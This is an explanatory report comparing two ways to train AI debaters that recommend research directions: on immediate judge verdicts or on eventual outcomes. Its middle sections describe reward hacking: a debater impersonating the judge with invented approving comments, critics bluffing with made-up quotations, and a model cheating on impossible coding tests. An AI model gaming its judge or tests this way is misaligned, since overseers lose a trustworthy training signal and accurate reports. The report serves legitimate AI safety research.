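# Training AI Debaters on Immediate Judge Verdicts or on Eventual Research Outcomes

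## The decision, the debate and the two possible rewards

Debate is a method of training AI systems in which two models argue in front of a judge, and the judge's decision becomes the reward from which both models learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided, hoping that two strong models would expose each other's mistakes. Choosing a research direction is such a question, because a laboratory must decide which line of research to pursue before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

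Two models, called debaters, can argue about which research direction the laboratory should fund, and a developer could then train them on either the verdict or the outcome. The verdict is the judge's decision or score, which is available as soon as the debate ends. The outcome is what happened to the direction after the laboratory pursued it, measured by a criterion the laboratory fixed in advance, and it takes months or years to learn.

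### Debate as a training game

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

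In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought about passports can now settle the matter, because the argument has come down to a fact that the judge can check. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. The best way to win is to be right when the claim holds, but otherwise training rewards judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors.

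The 2018 paper contained no trained debaters. In its one machine-learning experiment, an honest player and a lying player used search to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show a fixed classifier. They took turns choosing six pixels, and the honest player won on 88.9% of images. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time.

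In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later carried out full-scale training at Google DeepMind, using competition mathematics and a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The model writes a solution as Alice and a critique of that solution as Bob. A weaker model, frozen throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

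Debate can be used to train models as well as to get answers from finished ones. Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the models need only state their answers, without debating. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language post that shares its title with the paper, likewise keeps only the first response from one debater, Alice, at deployment. A laboratory that had trained debaters on research directions would therefore probably ask one model for a recommendation, with no opponent or judge. While a wrong verdict in a one-off debate affects one decision, a wrong verdict in training changes the model's parameters, and a judge that makes the same error thousands of times builds it into every later recommendation.

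### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring the actions it tries and adjusting it accordingly. πθ(a | s) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ (its adjustable numbers) takes action a in situation s. For a debater, s is the question and the debate so far, and a is its next speech. The reward r is the number that the action earns. With verdicts, r is the judge's score, such as the share of votes described above. With outcomes, the simplest choice is r = 1 if the direction met its criterion and r = 0 if not.

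Rewards can come at several moments, and the return adds them up:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one time step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so a reward r after d steps adds γᵈr to the return. For example, if a step is a month and γ is 0.99, a success worth 1 that arrives after 18 months adds about 0.83 (0.99¹⁸). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reports that practitioners set γ to 1 because they score the whole response as one unit. This practice suits immediate verdicts, but a developer who trains on eventual outcomes has to choose a value for γ.

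The policy gradient turns the return into a change in the parameters:

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log πθ(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that would increase the probability of the speech a. The step size α is a small positive number. The difference G − b sets how far to move and which way. The baseline b is an estimate of the expected return in that situation, such as the average over a batch of attempts at the same question. With a baseline of 0.5 for each role, the six-to-two verdict above gives Alice's speech a score of +0.25, so it becomes more likely, and Bob's a score of −0.25, so it becomes less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same rule for longer episodes, with an additional factor γᵏ⁻¹ in the update for the k-th action.

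Without a baseline, the update would push up the probability of every speech with a positive reward, even the bad ones, and only the differences in the size of the push would separate good speeches from bad over many samples. Subtracting b reduces the scatter of the updates. It does not bias them, because b times the last factor averages to zero over the policy's own actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, gives the right direction on average, but its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that learning can be slow. Lambert adds that the scatter is worse where rewards are sparse, with many samples scoring 0 or 1 instead of clustering together. Research outcomes scored as successes and failures are rewards of this kind.

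### No answer key for a research direction

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the judge. Kenton and colleagues chose competition mathematics because it has ground truth, so they could see whether training was working by comparing Alice's final answer with a reference answer. They did not use the reference answers in the reward for debate training. They argue that a developer would simply train on such answers where they exist, and that judges are needed for tasks without them, such as open-ended research.

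When the laboratory chooses a research direction, there is no ground truth to check yet, because the outcome will depend partly on luck and on how well the team does the work. Irving and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2018, observing that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. They also found a gap in their debate method for processes that involve chance. To check a long deterministic simulation, two debaters can keep halving the stretch in dispute until the judge has a single step to verify. If each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. They left open what protocol would prevent this. A forecast for a research programme resembles such a simulation, because a story in which each of the next 18 months goes reasonably well is easy to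 tell and hard to fault at any one point.

The gap matters more as AI systems take over research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this might happen in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. At first, AI agents run experiments and people set the directions. Later, the agents propose directions and whole research paradigms, while people review the results and allocate resources much as a funding body does.

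Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where anyone competent can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and they include deciding which research directions to pursue among these. As evidence, they cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. A model that learns from a systematically flawed signal will make the same mistakes, and optimisation concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Human approval of work on such a task therefore does not show that the work is correct.

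Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has mostly survived bad judgement because later experiments corrected it. They treat alignment as an exception, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake. This argument is weaker for a laboratory choosing between two ordinary research directions. A failed direction wastes time and money, but the laboratory can learn from it, and rewarding outcomes is a way to train the model on that lesson. Alignment directions are still difficult to judge by outcomes, because nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it misbehaves. The success criterion can only be a proxy, such as a score on an honesty test.

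The argument is conceptual, supported by historical episodes and the known faults of current models. One example is Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. This shows how models behave when they cannot meet a checkable criterion, but not how often people misjudge a research direction.

Bowkis and colleagues see two remedies, better oversight and generalisation. Better oversight would improve the training signal, for example through a debate that narrows a hard judgement to one decisive point. That point may still need judgement, and they find that existing protocols cannot properly recombine uncertain pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Generalisation would train a model on an easier, related task, such as predicting the results of existing experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over to the hard task,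 although checking whether it did requires judging the hard task. Training on verdicts is a form of better oversight, but training on outcomes fits neither remedy neatly, because the reward comes only once the hard question has become easier to answer.

### A laboratory with 40 choices a year

Suppose a laboratory makes 40 adopted choices a year, meaning choices between two research directions where it goes on to pursue the one it chose. Each choice follows a ten-minute debate. Before work starts, the laboratory writes down a success criterion, and 18 months later it checks whether the direction met it. These figures are invented, and the arithmetic on them is illustrative.

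| | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | When the ten-minute debate ends | 18 months after the choice |
| Number | Up to 52,560 a year from debates run back to back | At most 40 a year, after none for the first 18 months |
| Cost | Computing time, plus wages if people judge | A research project and a check at the end |
| Openness to manipulation | Debaters can exploit the judge's errors | Debaters can favour directions whose criterion is easy to meet |
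| Noise | Votes differ from one sample of the judge to the next | Luck and the quality of the work |
| Missing data | None | The rejected direction, and often the abandoned one |

The table understates how many more verdicts than outcomes the laboratory can collect. The laboratory needs only a question to get a verdict, so it can stage debates about proposals that it will never fund, and it can run many at once. Outcomes accumulate only as fast as the laboratory does research. After three years it will have made 120 choices and learned the results of the 60 that it made in the first 18 months. Those 60 outcomes add little cost, because the laboratory wanted the research anyway and pays extra only for the check. To get a sixty-first, it would have to pay for a whole new project.

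Human verdicts are expensive. Irving and colleagues proposed using a sample of them to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give, and letting that model judge most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to do this work in future, because a single attempt at a long task can contain millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person can assess quickly.

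Averaging repeated votes from an AI judge reduces random noise but not errors that all the votes share. If each vote were a fair coin toss, a single vote would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight independent votes, the number that Kenton and colleagues take, would have one of about 0.18. The laboratory sees only one outcome per project, because it cannot run the same project again with the same team and the same starting knowledge.

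A debater can also learn to exploit errors that the votes share. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players, and their own results depended on a word limit for the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise more broadly that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it, though their experiments covered only AI judges in mathematics. If this is right, it applies to a success criterion too. A debater whose reward depends on the criterion can learn to recommend safe, dull directions that are sure to meet it. If the same model also carries out the research, it may find ways to meet the criterion as written without producing the result the laboratory wanted. Because outcomes are so rare, this kind of exploitation would develop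 slowly, and the laboratory would be slow to notice it.

The laboratory never sees what would have happened had it pursued the rejected direction. It may also drop a direction before the check at month 18, most often because the work is going badly, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample. If it then scores only the projects that reached the check, it leaves out these failures, and debaters that recommended fragile directions receive higher rewards than they should.

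## Training debaters on immediate verdicts

The clearest evidence on verdicts as a training signal comes from a mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Their problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They held out half of the problems from training to test the model on questions it had not seen.

### How a round of training works

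Alice and Bob each reason privately before writing. Each debater's reasoning is hidden from the other and from the judge, who see only Alice's solution and Bob's short critique. In some runs, Alice then writes a rebuttal. The judge must vote for Alice if it finds Alice's original answer correct, and for Bob otherwise. It is instructed to disregard persuasive language and rule on the final answer.

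The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model than the debaters. When Kenton and colleagues had it solve the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The debaters started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. This setup imitates a developer using its previous model to train the next one. A fixed judge is simple to run and applies the same standard throughout training, but any error the debaters find in it also remains until training ends. If reward keeps rising and accuracy does not, the debaters may be exploiting such an error.

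Alice's reward r is its share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's is 1 − r. Eight votes give a finer score than a single vote, which could only be 0 or 1. Any rebuttal Alice writes earns the same r as the solution. The training program then reduces the reward for a critique or rebuttal that exceeds its word limit, in proportion to the excess. If a debater breaks the required format for private reasoning, the program replaces its whole reward with −1.

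One model plays both roles, so roughly half of each training batch updates it as Alice and half as Bob. Sharing parameters takes half the memory of two separate models, and Alice always faces an opponent of similar ability. But training is less stable, because what the model learns in one role can interfere with the other. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, the step size α in the policy gradient, by a factor of four to keep the two roles stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

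The win rate in such a game can stay steady while both debaters change strategy at the same pace, so a steady rate does not prove that training is going well. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched Alice from one stage of training against Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later stages. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last but none is better overall.

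For each problem, the program picks one turn to train at random. It generates the earlier turns once and holds them fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn, finishes each debate and collects the votes. If it has picked Bob's turn, it compares several critiques of the same solution, and training makes those that won more votes more likely. Because every version responds to the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems do not affect the comparison. A laboratory could do this with verdicts on research directions, but training on outcomes would require a separate project for every version of a speech that led to a different choice.

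### What happened to accuracy

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the single-player baseline, the judge reads Alice's solution without Bob taking part. In training on ground truth, a program that checks the final answer replaces the judge. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7% for debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for ground truth. Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two, or about 45%.

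The two-point gain is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent, even though a hard problem is hard on every attempt. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times with varying word limits and prompts, and ground-truth training once.

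After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas debate's accuracy levelled off near its best. Stopping training at the peak would avoid the baseline's decline, but a developer needs an answer key to find the peak. For a task like choosing research directions, where developers lack an answer key, stable accuracy matters more than the two-point difference.

To find out whether the judge was failing, Kenton and colleagues treated it as a classifier that labels each solution correct or incorrect, and compared its labels with the answer key. They summarised the comparison with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

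MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of incorrect ones it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A coefficient of 1 means every vote is right, and 0 means the votes are uncorrelated with the truth. The coefficient drops if Alice hacks the judge into accepting wrong answers or if Bob hacks it into rejecting right ones.

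A made-up example shows why this measure is more informative than reward. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 6 of the incorrect ones. Alice's average reward is 0.66 and the coefficient is about 0.64. Suppose that later in training Alice still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the incorrect ones. Alice's reward has risen to 0.96 although her mathematics hasn't improved, and the coefficient has fallen to 0.20. In the real experiment, the baseline's coefficient also declined steadily, while under debate it remained stable for much longer.

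### How Alice hacked the judge

In the baseline, Alice learned to impersonate the judge and Bob by adding comments to its solutions, written as though by one of them, that approved of the solution. This tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also came to rely on an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated Alice's steps.

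One transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 is already done. Alice answered 128. She assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary could have typed it in the morning, or it could arrive later in the afternoon. Her solution then continued with invented remarks in which Bob could find no flaw and the judge called the logic clean. The real judge went through the same steps, accepted the same assumption and voted for Alice.

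Tricks like this spread easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of the problems, it did much worse on new problems than on its training problems if it learned from ground truth, but the gap was far smaller if it learned from the judge. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses, which tend to be the same whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. They warn that a small number of hackable problems could therefore do disproportionate damage. The same could happen with research directions, since a way of describing a proposal that persuades the judge in one field would probably persuade it in others. The laboratory's debaters might learn it from a few debates and use it everywhere.

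Alice's late solutions under debate still contained shortcuts, but not the impersonation. In one, Alice looked for the minimum of an expression and evaluated it at a boundary value that no permitted numbers could reach. Bob explained the mistake in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against Alice. In another, Alice's solution was correct, but Bob objected to its handling of a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why debate kept the judge stable, or why accuracy levelled off below the result for ground truth.

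They also tried two simpler ways of protecting the judge without an opponent. In one, Alice had to write solutions in short numbered steps, which should be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took up capacity that the model needed for reasoning. In the other, the judge saw two of Alice's solutions side by side and picked the better one. Alice hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The second result should worry a laboratory that has to choose between two research directions, though it comes from a preliminary test with no critic.

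### Word limits and the critic's advantage

A critic is a second debater that can hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to the plain-language post by Kenton and colleagues. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, a good solution gets no more reward than a bad one, so Alice has nothing to learn from. A developer can detect this failure without an answer key, because Bob's win rate climbs towards 100% and the critiques get longer.

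With limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, the game stayed balanced enough for Alice to learn, and the three settings gave similar accuracy. At 150 words Bob wrote more aggressively, with bold type and emphatic claims, and sometimes dominated. A word limit is easy to enforce and worked here, but it rules out critiques that need more space. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may have prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors. The trade-off looks worse for research directions, because an objection to a programme might depend on a failed replication, a confounded measurement and an optimistic cost estimate, which 100 words would barely introduce.

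Bob also has the advantage of going second. According to the post, he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive whatever critique comes. This imbalance is partly deliberate. Only Alice's first answer matters at deployment, so Kenton and colleagues are content for Bob to argue as hard as possible, and even to lie, if that makes Alice's solutions better. In the transcripts, they found that Bob did identify real mistakes, but also used capital letters and insisted that the solution contained some catastrophic flaw.

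Telling Bob to be honest did not change what Bob learned. Kenton and colleagues wrote one prompt that asked Bob to confirm correct solutions and raise only material errors, and another that asked for the strongest case against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end rarely did so under either prompt. Both versions had learned the same habits, including quibbling over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Since Bob earns 1 − r, conceding lowers Bob's reward even when Alice is right.

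The same pressure worked in the developer's favour when Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Alice's accuracy started much lower, but training restored it to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending an error. This is encouraging for verdict training, although a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. The result does not show whether training would also remove a deceptive habit the model had learned earlier.

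### A weaker judge and an extra round

A laboratory's judge may be much weaker than its debaters, so Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems unaided. They compared the single-player baseline, debate with a critique, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal.

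The handicapped judge's correlation with the truth was most stable with the rebuttal, less stable with the critique alone, and least stable in the baseline. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the handicapped judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was with the critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the ordinary judge, which was already doing well without it. An extra turn therefore seems worth adding when the judge cannot assess the answer independently, which is likely the case for research directions.

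Against the handicapped judge, Bob bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. In the rebuttal, Alice answered in capital letters and accused Bob in turn. The judge with the rebuttal did at least go back to discussing mathematical details, and the solutions improved, which is what matters if the later turns serve only to improve the solutions. But a laboratory that also wanted to read the debates to learn why a research direction might fail would learn little from these transcripts.

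### When the critic made the judge reject correct answers

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, ended with less reassuring results. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, and its main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. One debater proposed a solution and the other criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

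Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate scored between a single-player baseline and training on ground truth, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen model itself as judge, the runs' results were hard to distinguish because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly.

By contrast, the Llama judge in the longer version agreed with the answer key much less often after about 50 training steps, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer version, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly.

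Proposals improved even as the judge got worse because the policy gradient subtracts a baseline b from each reward. The researchers calculated b separately for each role from eight attempts at the same problem. In an invented example, the proposer is right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. The average reward is then 0.55, so a correct solution scores 0.35 above average and an incorrect one 0.35 below. After the critic has learned to attack everything, the judge might accept 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. The average falls to 0.125, and a correct solution scores only 0.075 above it and an incorrect one 0.075 below. The update still points in the right direction, but the signal is about a fifth as strong, and it disappears once the critic is equally persuasive against good and bad solutions.

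The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic earns reward only by persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, with nothing to encourage honesty, and the critic always has the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They tested neither fix, and are unsure whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler failures would replace the ones they fixed. The penalty also requires someone to decide that a critique was spurious, and if the judge decides, the proposer gains a new way to hack the judge.

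Their evidence is thin in places. The published runs use one random starting point (seed) for each setting, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's. They regard the comparison more as an illustration than as a ranking of methods. The finding about the critic's behaviour is easier to accept, because Kenton and colleagues saw something very similar when they removed the word limit.

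### Why the two experiments differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Plenty of room for the model to improve | Largely solved before training |
| Length | Critique of at most 50 to 150 words, with no limit on private reasoning | 768 tokens for each stage, including private reasoning |
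| Last speaker | Bob, or Alice if there is a rebuttal | Always the critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One seed for each setting |
| Judge's decisions | Stable for much of training | Rejected more correct answers over time |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could solve most of MATH at the start, and they think the other researchers kept its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. When most proposals are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, and its quickest way to earn reward is to invent them.

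The word limit is at least as plausible an explanation. A critique could run to 768 tokens, several times the space Bob had, and Bob also hacked the judge when there was no limit. The much smaller judge and the critic's having the last word would also make hacking more likely. The two experiments differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. Accuracy also did not decline in the Qwen experiment as it did at Google DeepMind without debate, so the Qwen experiment could not test whether debate would have prevented such a decline.

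A laboratory choosing research directions should expect the same failure as with the Qwen critic. An honest critic eventually has nothing to say against a correct mathematical solution because it contains no real flaw, but any research proposal has real weaknesses, and a critic can attack each one accurately without indicating which will matter. A judge that reacts to the strength of the attack would reject sound and unsound directions alike.

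### Assigned sides and what the judge learns from

Earlier debate training used a different game. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned each debater an answer to defend. The questions were about short stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge could see only the passages from them that the debaters quoted. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. They trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation, which samples two versions of a speech and trains the model to favour the one that did better with the judge.

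The trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31% before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy when reading their debates rose by 4 percentage points. Judge accuracy showed no such improvement with a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Debate training also nearly doubled the number of words that speeches quoted from the story, while the model trained without an opponent appeared to quote less and repeated itself more.

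Rebuttal helped judges less than the inventors of debate had hoped. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two opposing speeches written independently, and 68% after reading only one side. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the case for both answers, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttal changed the judge's mind.

Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement, which free choice does not. In the Qwen experiment, two debaters who could each propose a solution often proposed the same one, and then either agreed or argued about trivial details. So the final setup had one proposer and one critic, the arrangement that Kenton and colleagues also used. But when sides are assigned in training, the model earns its reward half of the time by defending the wrong answer, and it never chooses the answer it would recommend. A developer who wants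 a good recommendation from one model at deployment needs the first speaker to choose its answer freely. If training with assigned sides failed, the debaters would win more often without making better recommendations.

### Does the critic need training?

All of these experiments train the critic, which is expensive and gives it the chance to learn bad habits. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 whether the effort is worthwhile, using a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-N sampling. Instead of changing a model's parameters, best-of-N draws several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If the judge ranks N stored answers from 1 (worst) to N (best), then drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the answer of rank k with probability

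(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 stored answers, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. Increasing n therefore simulates stronger training against the judge.

The researchers used 28 questions covering programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each question, they collected 50 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as judge. To optimise the critic, they favoured the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for a solution. They then favoured the solutions that still scored well after those critiques.

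On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where it raised the solver's win rate by more than it should have. A laboratory that adds a rebuttal should therefore check whether the solver's win rate rises while its accuracy falls.

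On average, a critic selected for its effect on the judge led to almost the same accuracy as an ordinary critic that had only received instructions. Stronger selection helped on about half of the ten programming questions, because it found critiques that worked out a case in which the program failed. It reduced accuracy on a question where no critic could work out such a case.

One of the successful critiques led the judge to the right verdict with false evidence. The program under review was supposed to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The critique's counterexample was a network with a centre and two end points, for which the program gave 6 and the critique gave the true average as 4. The judge's probability that the program was correct had been 0.59 with a weaker critique, and it fell to zero with this one. The program was wrong,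 but so was the critique. The true average is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end point and an average of four more to reach the other. A reward for the judge's verdict reinforces the critique's false calculation along with its correct conclusion.

These results conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline and concluded that Alice and Bob have to train together. The difference in methods probably explains much of the conflict. Best-of-N selects among answers the model already produces, separately for each question, so it cannot spread a rare trick from one question to the others. Impersonating the judge did spread this way during real training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation, and also that it switched off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. With enough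 training, Alice might learn to beat a fixed critic, just as she might learn to beat a fixed judge. For a short training run, a fixed critic is a reasonable first choice because it cannot develop the Qwen critic's habits. If Alice's win rate rose while accuracy fell, that would show the fixed critic was no longer enough.

Any critic, fixed or trained, has to know something that the judge does not. *When does debate help a weak judge?* studied debate between already-trained models on code and logic. It found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that the judge's labels were about as accurate without the rebuttals. It recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad before using debate to set rewards in a new field. A laboratory could run this check on old research proposals whose results it knows. If the critic cannot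 pick out the failures, its speeches will add persuasion but no useful information.

Better theoretical incentives do not guarantee that a model will learn the intended behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a more elaborate game in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. Stronger models checked the smallest claims, and those checks determined the rewards. In theory an honest prover should do well, but the models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Because the models were so small, the result may not carry over to stronger debaters, but it weakens any argument that relies only on the theory of the game.

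### Failures that only an answer key revealed

Every experiment in this section used questions whose answers could be checked against reference answers in mathematics, hidden tests in programming, or the correct option in reading. Except in Guan and Hou's experiment and the comparison runs on ground truth, the researchers kept these answers out of the rewards and used them to measure accuracy. These measurements showed that the baseline's rising reward was a sign of failure and that the Qwen critic was causing correct solutions to be rejected. A laboratory training on research directions, without such answers to check against, would have taken the rising reward for success.

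A developer can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. These include a critic that wins nearly every debate, speeches that grow longer or louder, judge evaluations that shrink, and comments that impersonate another participant. The developer can also test the debaters with a judge they have never trained against. When Arnesen and colleagues did this, their debaters' win rates under the new judge had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the old one. For models trained without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

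For tasks without checkable answers, Kenton and colleagues propose a similar safeguard: train with a small judge and use a more powerful one, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. A stronger judge would probably have caught the impersonation. The safeguard offers less protection against errors that both judges share, and a stronger judge trained on the same literature as the small one is likely to overrate the same fashionable research directions.

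## How far a verdict on a research direction can be trusted

A judge can prefer the wrong research direction even when no debater has learned to exploit the judge. The case for debate depends on how often this happens. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists good human input among the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how well AI models judge research proposals when nobody is trying to mislead them.

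### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, measures how often models pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about safety research. The ten researchers recruited to judge them had between six months and four years of experience. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

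Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of the pair they had not spoken to 68% of the time. Every other combination of discussion and confidence gave between 42% and 59%, so neither was enough alone. After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

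Baig and colleagues included in the benchmark only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human accuracy. That estimate varies between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

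A laboratory should not expect 77% agreement on its own choices, because it hardly needs a debate when one direction is plainly better, and the researchers agreed on ordinary pairs about as often as they would by chance.

Agreement is also weak evidence about which direction would succeed, since nobody carried out the proposals. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, such as the direction that would have met the laboratory's criterion, and that two experts each find it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

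p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate experts make errors independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and even 53% agreement implies about 62%. The calculation fails if they share errors. Experts who agree 77% of the time could then each be right anywhere between about 12% and 88% of the time. Physicists once agreed that the luminiferous aether existed, and they were wrong. A model that matched the experts could replace a colleague's feedback on a proposal, but it would make the same mistakes.

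### How AI judges compare with the experts

No model came close to 77%. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models scored as low as 41%, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though they lead on more general tests. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

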